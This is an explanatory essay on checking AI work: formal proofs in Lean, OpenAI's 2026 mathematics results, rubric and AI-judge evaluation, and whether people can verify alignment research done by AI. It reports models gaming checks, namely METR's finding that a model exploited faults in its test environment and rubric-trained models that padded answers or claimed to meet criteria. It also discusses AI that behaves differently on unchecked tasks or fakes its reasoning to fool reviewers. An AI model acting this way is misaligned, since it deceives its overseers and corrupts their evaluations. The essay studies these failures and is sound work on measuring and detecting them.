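A formal proof is the strictest check on this list. Once a proof assistant such as Lean has accepted the proof, nobody has to read the steps. *Automation and Validation* describes writing such proofs as extremely tedious and labor-intensive for people, but AI has greatly reduced the work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that an OpenAI model spent about 88 hours on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 translating it into Lean and checking it. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, had AI write formal proofs for open problems on a large scale, because ordinary AI proofs are too unreliable.

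Lean itself could contain a bug, but a false result would get through only if its proof happened to depend on that bug. A simpler problem is that Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, though it prints a warning and anyone can search the files for the word.

The bigger risk is that Lean has checked a correct proof of the wrong statement. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every whole number whose cube is 571,777 is even, because no whole number has that cube and so the claim has no exceptions. It will also accept a proof that every such number is odd. A person who reads the statement may not notice that no number meets its condition. A condition that can never hold is much harder to spot in a long formal statement with dozens of definitions.

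Formal proofs about software have the same weakness. *Automation and Validation* gives the example of collision avoidance programs for Amazon's drones. The formally verified ones were guaranteed to work if both objects flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, which real aircraft don't do. Comparing the formal statement with the situation you care about usually takes far less reading than checking the proof, but it requires someone who understands both the formal language and the subject.

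### AI mathematics since October 2025

AI companies have used these checks in research mathematics, with mixed results. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI counts 1,217 problems there, 652 of them unsolved. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

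The mistake here was the post's claim that the problems had been unsolved, when the only evidence for that was a label on a website. Finding those papers was still useful, and the proofs in them may all have been fine. Lean couldn't have caught the mistake, because whether somebody has already solved a problem isn't a mathematical question.

Real solutions followed within months. In January 2026, Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems* reported an AI solution, later confirmed by a proof assistant, to an open problem. Proofs without such confirmation remained hard to judge. In February, several AI systems tried First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions the organisers had kept secret. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned some of the AI solutions that had looked credible at first.

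On August 1, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reports that the company released a 249-page manuscript together with Lean proofs of all ten results, with no uses of "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, two of which settled Erdős problems.

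The Navier–Stokes announcement came on September 8, with a Lean proof. On October 6, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported discrepancies between that proof and the written paper. These probably don't invalidate the result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean version accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the result stands, but the Lean check doesn't cover the written argument that mathematicians are trying to read.

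On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. Within a day it withdrew three of them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The company said its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but other reports credit outside experts.

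By late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

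Someone has to read these proofs, and that is going slowly. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Some are close to unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have binned it. She also asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and it called it "a serious hallucination". ChatGPT's answer doesn't settle much, since a model can reject a correct proof as well as accept a wrong one.

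People have a growing number of proofs to read. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

A dispute over physics shows how much can depend on the formal statement. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another problem with a $1 million prize. OpenAI left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists, who released the Lean code in November together with their assessment. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem excludes this form unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory, which he says OpenAI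 hasn't done. Woit is a harsh critic, and the committee was much more positive. But his objection could hold even if the proof has no errors, because Lean checks whether the proof is valid, not whether the theorem meets the prize's requirements.

Other major claims are still at different stages of checking. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The proof has made his own work easier, but nobody had confirmed it by late November, and he doubted that anyone understood it. The same report says that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November that he obtained with Claude. Researchers reportedly verified it within about a week, but this account is second-hand and gives no details.

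### Trying until something passes

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Willison (2026) had noticed the same gap in August, when OpenAI said each of the ten solutions cost less than $2,000 but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

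The failures matter because they affect how far you can trust a pass. As before, let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right and *m* the share of wrong answers that the check misses. Assume that the check never rejects a right answer. Out of many attempts, the check accepts a share *p* that are right and a share (1 − *p*)*m* that are wrong. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

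(1 − *p*)*m* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*).

Suppose a check accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. If 70% of 1,000 attempts are right, it accepts 700 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so about 4% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only 5% of the attempts are right, the same check accepts 50 right answers and 95 wrong ones, so about 66% of the accepted answers are wrong.

| Attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are wrong, if the check misses 1 in 10 | The same, if it misses 1 in 100 |
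|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 19% | 2% |
| 5% | 66% | 16% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% |

People often get into the bottom rows without noticing, because they tell an AI to keep trying until its answer passes. On an easy task, the first or second attempt passes and is probably right. On a task that is beyond the AI, every attempt is wrong, but if each has a one-in-ten chance of passing anyway, at least one of twenty attempts will pass 88% of the time. The user sees one accepted answer in both cases, so it helps to count the attempts. An answer that passed on the first try deserves more trust than one that passed on the twentieth, unless the check is as strict as multiplying out a cube root.

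If only 5% of attempts are right, a check can miss no more than about 1 wrong answer in 360 if fewer than 5% of the answers it accepts are to be wrong. Two checks that each miss a tenth of wrong answers would together miss 1 in 100, but only if their misses are independent. A second language model that tends to miss the same errors as the first adds much less.

This is also why the Lean proofs matter so much among OpenAI's manuscripts. Lean accepts almost no invalid proofs, so the number of failed attempts matters little for those results, provided the formal statement is right. For the other results, nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the share of false passes, because it depends on the success rate and on how good the company's other checks were.

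### Passing the check without doing the task

The calculation assumes that wrong answers get through by luck. A system that can adapt to the check may get them through far more often. In reinforcement learning, a false pass earns the same reward as a right answer, so if exploiting a gap in the check is easier than doing the task, training will tend to push the system towards the gap. Instructions can have a similar effect. If you tell an AI to make a check pass, the check becomes the specification, and the AI may meet it in ways you didn't intend.

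This has already made AI harder to measure. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

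When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, the estimated time horizon was about 11 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks then had no data. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

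The three estimates come from the same runs and differ only in what counts as a pass. Even the lowest depends on METR noticing the cheating, since any cheating it missed counts as a success in all three. METR also warns that if later models appear to cheat much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

METR believes that prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so it helps to describe the result you want rather than the test you will use, and to say which methods are off limits. It also helps to keep some tests where the AI can't see or change them, and to look at how it got its answer in a random sample of the cases that passed. A result much better than you expected is worth examining even if it isn't in the sample.

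## Open-ended tasks

*Open-ended tasks*, such as writing an essay or a business plan, have many acceptable answers and no agreed, quick test of which ones are good, whereas anyone can check a cube root by cubing it. A task can lack such a test for at least four reasons, and what helps with one may not help with another.

### Why some work has no quick check

People may disagree about what makes a good answer. One teacher may mark an essay mainly on its argument and another mainly on its style, without either making a mistake. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people per task scored samples of work using the same written criteria. They agreed most about images, which they could compare with an external target, and less about the two open-ended tasks. An AI that scored the same work agreed less with people on those two tasks, but because people also agreed less with each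 other there, the paper attributes the drop to the tasks rather than to the AI. Choosing one reader to satisfy will remove this kind of disagreement, but marking more carefully won't.

Other results come too late. Wei's diet takes years to test, and a firm that opens a second shop may need two years to find out whether it makes money. Even then, the owner sees only one result. The shop might have failed because roadworks closed the street, and nobody can know what the money would have earned elsewhere. Researchers can reduce this problem for the diet by comparing thousands of people who follow it with thousands who don't, but the owner can't make that kind of comparison with one shop.

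A claim that something is absent is hard to check because you have to look everywhere it could be. Suppose an AI reads a 200-page contract and lists the clauses that could cost you money. You can check each listed clause by turning to its page, but to confirm that the list is complete you have to read the whole contract. A report that claims to cover all the important risks in an industry is even harder to check, because you never finish looking for others.

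Sometimes people find out what they want only when they see a result. You might ask for a short, funny speech for a colleague's retirement party, and notice only when you read it that the jokes about his age are unkind. Someone who wanted the real cube root of −8 could have asked for it, but nobody can list in advance everything that might be wrong with a speech. You can judge the finished speech in five minutes, but you have to read each version yourself because you can't write a specification that lets a program judge it for you.

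### Do tasks fall into three classes?

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorts tasks by how far the request determines the answer. Call the request *X* and the wanted answer *Y*. The entropy *H*(*Y*) measures the uncertainty about the answer in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the number of bits that reading the request removes. The *reliability ceiling*, which no model can exceed however large it is, is

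*R* = *I*(*X*;*Y*) / *H*(*Y*).

For example, suppose the wanted text is one of eight equally likely versions, which makes 3 bits of uncertainty. The request rules out four of them and so removes 1 bit, which puts the ceiling at 1/3. Asking whether the text is for customers or investors would remove another bit. The choice between the last two versions depends on the taste of whoever reads it. Majumdar writes the gap as

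1 − *R* = δᵣ + δᵤ,

where δᵣ is the part that more information could close and δᵤ is the subjective part. Both are 1/3 here, so better instructions could raise the ceiling to 2/3 but no higher. This gives three classes:

- *Fully verifiable* tasks have no gap. Majumdar's examples are arithmetic, formal proofs and code with a complete specification.
- *Ideally verifiable* tasks have a gap that more information would close, as in factual questions and medical diagnosis.
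- *Unverifiable* tasks have a subjective gap that no information closes, as in creative writing and open-ended advice.

Majumdar proves that no fixed test that sees only the request and the answer can always be right for unverifiable tasks. If one person would accept an answer to a request and another would reject it, the test's single verdict must be wrong for one of them.

The proof seems sound, but the classes are a poor guide to what you can check. "Verifiable" here means that the facts determine the answer, which has little to do with how hard it is to confirm. For example, counting the prime factors of a 2,000-digit number is fully verifiable in this sense, and Majumdar acknowledges that such tasks can be computationally intractable.

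Results that arrive late also fit badly into Majumdar's categories. Majumdar describes the closable gap as information that exists and that somebody could supply, and the subjective gap as information with no fixed value. A shop's sales two years from now aren't subjective, but nobody can supply them today. If they count as closable, then a business strategy is "ideally verifiable", which doesn't help an owner who has to decide this month. A claim that nothing is missing also counts as ideally verifiable, but to know that you have supplied all the missing information, you would have to check another claim that nothing is missing.

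A task's class can also depend on who the work is for. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as information that somebody could supply, so a poem for one reader with settled tastes is ideally verifiable, while the same poem for a magazine's readers is unverifiable. Most real tasks mix classes, and even an essay contains dates and quotations that anyone can look up.

As evidence, Majumdar compares the top scores on standard tests. On most writing tests, the leading models had similar scores well below the maximum, as if they had hit a ceiling. On all the mathematics tests where the leading models had similar scores, the top scores were nearly perfect. That fits the theory, but the scores may also be similar because developers use similar methods, and Majumdar notes that nobody can observe the ceiling directly. The scheme is most useful for separating the two gaps. If an answer is poor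 because information is missing, you can supply it, and if it is poor because readers differ, you can say which reader to write for.

### A two-page memo

Suppose the owner of a small firm that services coffee machines in one city asks an AI for a two-page memo on whether to expand to a neighbouring city. The memo cites the neighbouring city's business register, which lists 1,200 cafés and restaurants, and assumes that the firm will win 5% of them, or 60 customers, within two years. At $1,500 a year each, they would bring in $90,000 a year. A technician and a van would cost $67,000 a year, leaving $23,000, so the memo recommends expanding.

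| What to check | Who can check it, and when | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The sums | Anyone, in two minutes | Whether the figures that went in are right |
| The citation for 1,200 cafés | Anyone, in five minutes | How many of them need the service |
| The same figures on both pages | Anyone, in five minutes | Whether the memo repeats a wrong figure |
| The price and the costs | Someone in the trade, in an hour or two | Whether competitors will cut their prices |
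| Nothing important is missing | Someone in the trade, with no natural end | Whatever that person doesn't know either |
| The firm wins 5% of the cafés | Nobody for two years | What the firm would have earned by staying out |

The missing item might be that most cafés borrow their machines from a coffee supplier, which services them for free. Someone in the trade would probably know this, but nothing on the two pages mentions it. If 900 of the 1,200 cafés do this, the firm would have to win a fifth of the remaining 300 to get its 60 customers. The memo could also pass every check that takes minutes and its recommendation still be wrong because the firm wins only 3% of the cafés. The firm would then have 36 customers and $54,000 in revenue, and lose $13,000 a year.

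Readers can easily give the recommendation credit for passing these checks anyway. When a person writes a memo, correct sums and working citations show that the writer took some care, and so probably thought about the customers too. Cunningham sketches a model in which readers see only the total of a work's quality and its polish. This total is a good guide to quality as long as better work also tends to be more polished. When AI makes polish easy to produce, everybody's work is polished and the total becomes a worse guide to quality.

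Passing the quick checks is weaker evidence of a sound recommendation when an AI wrote the memo, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose half of all recommendations are sound. If people's memos pass 90% of the time when the recommendation is sound and 45% of the time when it isn't, a pass raises the chance that the recommendation is sound from 50% to 67%. If the rates for an AI's memos are 95% and 90%, a pass raises that chance only to 51%. The quick checks are still worth making because a wrong total needs correcting anyway, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the owner should expand.

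The owner would learn more by working out what the recommendation depends on. Dividing $67,000 by $1,500 gives 44.7, so the firm needs 45 customers, or 3.75% of the cafés on the register, to break even. The owner can test whether that many would sign up by phoning cafés chosen at random. The arithmetic is the same as for a random sample of answers. If 5% of the cafés would sign up, 20 calls would still find none 36% of the time, and it takes 59 calls to bring that chance below 5%. The calls are an imperfect test, because people who sound interested on the phone may not sign up. *Rethinking Verifiability* makes the general point that a problem with only a weak check often contains smaller problems with stronger checks.

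### AI agents on unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on whole research projects. It used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the AI couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have changed in ways that a prediction model wasn't built for. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own model calls and separate credit for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

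The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper on personas, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the other agent had tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that none could. Both reviewers criticised the datasets, which were mostly small and either artificial or hand-picked, and found the writing hard to follow.

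Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer. In about fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it named many of the faults that people later raised. But it mixed the serious faults with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how good the AI reviewer was, since one that rejected everything would also have been right both times.

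The agents did well at work that gives quick feedback, such as getting code to run, and badly at deciding what evidence would answer the question. But they also failed at something easy to check, since both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. The evidence is thin, coming from five runs on two papers, including two pilots and a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models may do better.

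### Checklists and rubrics

People can check parts of a document even when nobody can check the whole. Cunningham predicts that documents will come with a checklist that several language models have filled in, with lines such as "Factual claims are accurate" and "Central idea is novel". The checklist for a tax return would contain the tax rules, and the one for a legal memo would contain the citations. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides some support for this, citing a 2025 study in which yes-or-no checklists raised agreement.

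Some items on Cunningham's list are harder to check than others, though. You can look up a factual claim, but an idea is "novel" only if nobody has had it before, which is another claim about absence. The post about ten "unsolved" Erdős problems was wrong on this point. The coffee memo could also satisfy every item on the list and still not be good advice.

A *rubric* is a checklist with points. An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the usual score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight:

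score = (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ),

where each *c* is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each *w* is the criterion's weight.

Developers like rubrics because reinforcement learning needs a reward, and most work has no answer key. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical questions. A larger model had used reference answers to write 7 to 20 scoring criteria for each question. They tested the small model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with scoring criteria by doctors. The best version scored up to 31% higher than a model trained with a judge that marked each answer from 1 to 10. Rubrics also helped AI judges, especially smaller ones, pick an answer doctors had approved over a deliberately altered one. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes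 training that combined exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions and did better than either alone.

Training a model to score well on a rubric can raise its score while making its answers worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three leading models compare a medical model's answers before and after such training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less accurate and less relevant.

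Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics are at fault. About 90% of the rubric weight went to whether an answer contained something, and only about 9% to whether it avoided something bad or whether the judge confirmed that a claim was true. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should contain.

The choice of judge also mattered. When the cheap model GPT-4o-mini assigned the rewards, the three leading models unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria the medical model was newly credited with meeting late in training. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

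*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies another cause: rubrics add up points. Training on medical rubrics raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score for getting the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0, measured on criteria that doctors wrote and that weren't used in training. The model could miss the decision that mattered and make up the points with easy advice. Given the message "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long text.

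The same thing could happen with the coffee memo. If a rubric has 20 criteria worth a point each, and one of them is to find out who services the machines now, a memo that misses it can still score 95%. If that criterion and four others about customers count only when the memo meets all five, the same memo scores 75%. When the researchers grouped their medical criteria in this way, and added conditions that cancel a group's points, the score for the main decision was 36.8, better than 26.0 but well below the untrained model's 54.1. An AI applied the doctors' criteria throughout, so no doctor has confirmed the drop.

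The harm also depends on the kind of work. For writing and dialogue, judges without a rubric preferred the model trained with ordinary rubrics to the untrained one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to wrong rewards, but notes that training with rubrics depends strongly on the judge's quality. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned points by claiming to be correct or to meet the criteria. Their scores fell when a judge marked them again with instructions not to reward the claims alone. A memo could earn a point in the same way if it included a claim that all the major risks had been considered.

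### AI judges and expert panels

An AI can also judge a document as a whole. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that in subjective fields strong AI judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. But agreement depends on the task. In *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, three AI judges with a detailed rubric agreed closely with a security expert, with a kappa of 0.94 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), AI judges decided whether extracts from human rights cases were enough to explain the outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair, which means a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4.

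Each of these studies relied on one expert, and the legal one covered only 30 documents. Still, the difference makes sense. With a detailed rubric, judging a response to a break-in mostly means checking whether the agent did particular things, while whether a court case has been explained sufficiently is partly a matter of opinion.

AI judges also have known biases. They tend to favour long answers and answers from their own model family, and the order of two answers can affect which one they prefer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* notes that AI essay graders give lower marks than people and penalise small errors that people discount. According to *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), it is unclear whether an AI judge can tell when it has too little information to give a verdict.

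An AI judge can be consistent and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Several AI judges can also agree with each other more than they agree with people, so *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) measures the two kinds of agreement separately. Before relying on an AI judge, you can test it on good and bad work that an expert has already rated, whereas the AI reviewer in Kirgis's experiment saw only bad examples. A mixed panel may also help, since *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* mentions a panel of small judges from different model families that tracked human ratings better than one large judge.

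Human experts disagree too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Both figures are possible if, for example, each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100. If they disagree about 25 papers, each has accepted 12 or 13 that the other rejected, or about half of its list. Committees that chose 25 papers at random would disagree about 37 or 38, so the experts did better than chance, but not by much. An AI judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other may therefore still be quite unreliable.

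A larger panel evens out individual differences in taste, but not mistakes that all its members share. It also takes a lot of expert time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because a thorough review took experts days.

### Track records

You can also trust a source because it has been right before. Cunningham expects reputation to matter more when the truth depends on facts outside the work, as with the coffee memo, and less when people can judge quality from the work itself, because AI can do that easily.

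A track record has to consist of results, because impressions are unreliable. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* reports that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. But results accumulate slowly in open-ended work. Suppose an adviser has judged 14 out of 20 new markets correctly. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so even 20 results are only moderately strong evidence. A small firm that considers one new market a year would need 20 years to collect them, and by then it would be using a different AI. Developers could collect results from thousands of firms, but these would still arrive years later and describe an old model. Track records are more useful for tasks that come up often and have results within weeks, such as forecasting next month's sales.

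### Should people keep AI to checkable work?

Someone who used AI only for tasks with reliable checks would never ask it for a strategy, an essay or career advice, which are among the things people most want help with. Majumdar recommends that firms divide such tasks, leaving the subjective part to a person and automating the rest. The owner of the coffee firm could have an AI collect the figures and do the sums, and then decide alone whether 5% is realistic. This works only if the owner can judge that well. An owner who doesn't know the new city may guess no better than the AI, and may not be able to afford a consultant.

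People also rely on doctors whose advice they can't check, but others have done some of the checking for them. Medical schools and licensing boards have tested the doctor, colleagues may notice bad treatment, and a harmed patient can complain or sue. A model can work through thousands of test cases in a day, which makes it easier to test than a doctor if the cases resemble real ones and the test measures what patients need. The model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* improved on a large medical test while it got worse at the decisions that mattered most. A popular model's mistake can also harm more people than a doctor's, because the model can repeat it to everyone who asks, while a doctor treats only her own patients.

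A draft or an idea can help even if nobody has verified it. If you ask for twenty names for a shop, you need only one that you like, and reading the other nineteen takes a minute. Kirgis's reviewers rejected both papers but found some minor results interesting, and they thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. In these cases the person still checks the output, by recognising a good suggestion.

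Drafts are riskier than lists of ideas because someone who starts from a draft may correct what is there without thinking about what is missing. The owner of the coffee firm might dispute the 5% and never ask who services the machines now. Writing down your own questions before opening the draft takes ten minutes and gives you something to compare the draft with.

The harm an unchecked answer can do also depends on how you use it. The owner risks very little by using the memo to decide whether to spend a day phoning cafés. If the calls go well, the firm could send its current technician to the new city one day a week for three months before hiring anyone or buying a van. A wrong recommendation would then waste a few weeks of the technician's time instead of $67,000 a year.

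## Could people check alignment research done by AI?

AI companies have begun to have AI systems do alignment research, where a missed error could do serious harm. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that AI may soon do most of the work of making AI more capable. If only people work on making it safe, they will probably run out of time, because people are slow and few of them are experts in alignment. To keep up, AI would have to do much of the safety research too, and some of that research would come from systems that nobody has firm grounds to trust.

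Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, wants to build an automated alignment researcher and leave people to evaluate its work. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he claims that evaluating the research is "a lot easier" than doing it. If so, people could use research from an AI they don't trust, just as they can use a cube root from any source. But if he is wrong, they may accept a safety method that doesn't work and so release a dangerous system.

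### Flaws that are easy to confirm

Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike expects this to stop working as AI takes on harder tasks, because people don't get better at judging answers as AI improves. He proposes using AI to help people judge. For example, people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program written by a language model, but a second model can point to a line and name an input that makes it go wrong. People can confirm such a bug much more easily than they can find it.

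Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, takes a similar view. In the comments on Leike's 2022 post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, he writes that recognising an attack on a cipher is easier than coming up with one.

A bug report of this kind is a certificate, like the order of towns that proves a map has a round trip. But there is usually no certificate that a piece of research has no flaws. If the critic finds nothing, either the research is sound or the critic missed something.

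Leike suggests a way to measure how much critics help. A person or an AI puts a subtle flaw into a copy of an AI's answer to a real question. Each judge then sees either the original or the flawed copy, chosen at random, and some of the judges can use a critic. If the critic helps, those judges will find the planted flaw more often. His team tried AI critics on summaries written by an AI, summaries written by people, and summaries that people wrote with a subtle flaw on purpose. Judges found more flaws in all three kinds when they could read the critiques, though Leike described the effect as still rather subtle.

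Newer critics are presumably better than the early models used in that experiment. But people can only plant the kinds of flaws they think of. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that a critic might also detect signs of tampering rather than the flaw itself. Even a critic that finds the serious flaws may not help much if it mixes them with minor ones, as the AI reviewer in Kirgis's experiment did.

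Some flaws are hard to confirm even after a critic points them out. For example, proving that a program has a bug may take a complicated test, which may have bugs of its own. Leike would then use another assistant to check the test. He describes a series of levels of tasks. At level one, people can judge the work without help. At level two, they need an assistant that does only level-one tasks, and at level three, they need one that does level-two tasks.

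Leike thinks level two would already help alignment research a lot, because it would exclude all research with flaws that people could confirm once somebody pointed them out. It would still let through research with flaws that people couldn't confirm even then. He considers knowing when to trust the assistant an open problem, since a model might learn to recognise tasks that its trainers can't check and behave differently on those.

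### Proposals that only look right

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected under *A minimal viable product for alignment* that if you select research because it looks promising to a reviewer, you also select research that fools the reviewer. Another participant illustrated this with numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ different texts would look to a reviewer like promising alignment proposals, and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. The chance that a promising text is correct is then

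2¹⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰ = 1 / 2¹⁰⁰,

or less than one in 10³⁰. Choosing the most promising ones doesn't help, because the reviewer has already used up what appearance can reveal. Wentworth made the same argument about the set of all ten-page documents.

Christiano replied that the argument applies equally to proposals by people. Most of the persuasive documents a person could write are also wrong, yet people produce good research because they don't pick documents at random. The same is true of code written by AI. Far more programs pass a set of tests than are good, but METR's maintainers would still have accepted roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed.

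Wentworth thinks proposals written by people differ from those written by AI because people know how they arrived at their proposals, so they can trust the process and not just the result. They can also explain their thinking to others, and a train of thought is harder for a person to fake than a conclusion. An AI may think so differently from people that faking a line of reasoning they can follow would be easier for it than actually reasoning that way.

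Christiano agrees that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the evaluation is short. He thinks doing good work rapidly becomes easier if the evaluation is long and well-informed critics look for holes, though this depends on the field. He places alignment somewhere between mathematics, where checking is much easier than producing, and fields where everything depends on complicated judgements. He also points out that if good proposals are no easier to recognise than to produce, a person who solved the problem would struggle to convince anybody else.

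A third participant fears the opposite, that people will be convinced too easily, and gives the example of AES, a widely used cipher. Designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had spent on learning what attacks a cipher must withstand, and nobody has proved it secure yet. This compares the design of one cipher with the effort of learning to check ciphers in general, which cryptographers made once and could then draw on for every later design. Alignment researchers may have done little of that learning so far. If so, learning how to check could be most of the work, even if each check is quick afterwards.

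In the same discussion, Leike separated a strong claim from a weak one. The strong claim is that people without help would never accept a bad proposal, which he thought was probably untrue. He put more weight on accepting bad proposals than on rejecting good ones, because an AI can always produce another proposal. The weak claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them, and he was fairly optimistic about that.

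### The ignorant client

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth starts from a comedy sketch. A client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to AI to be in the client's position, not knowing what they need, which questions to ask, or whether their request makes sense.

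Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed, and getting the answer yes. Researchers look inside the model and find no sign of deception. The model was only working out what text usually follows such a question. The person in charge concludes that the answer can be trusted, although it was never an estimate of whether people would be happy. Wentworth thinks at least 30% of the people who favour handing alignment research to AI would notice this mistake, but he expects real mistakes to be subtler.

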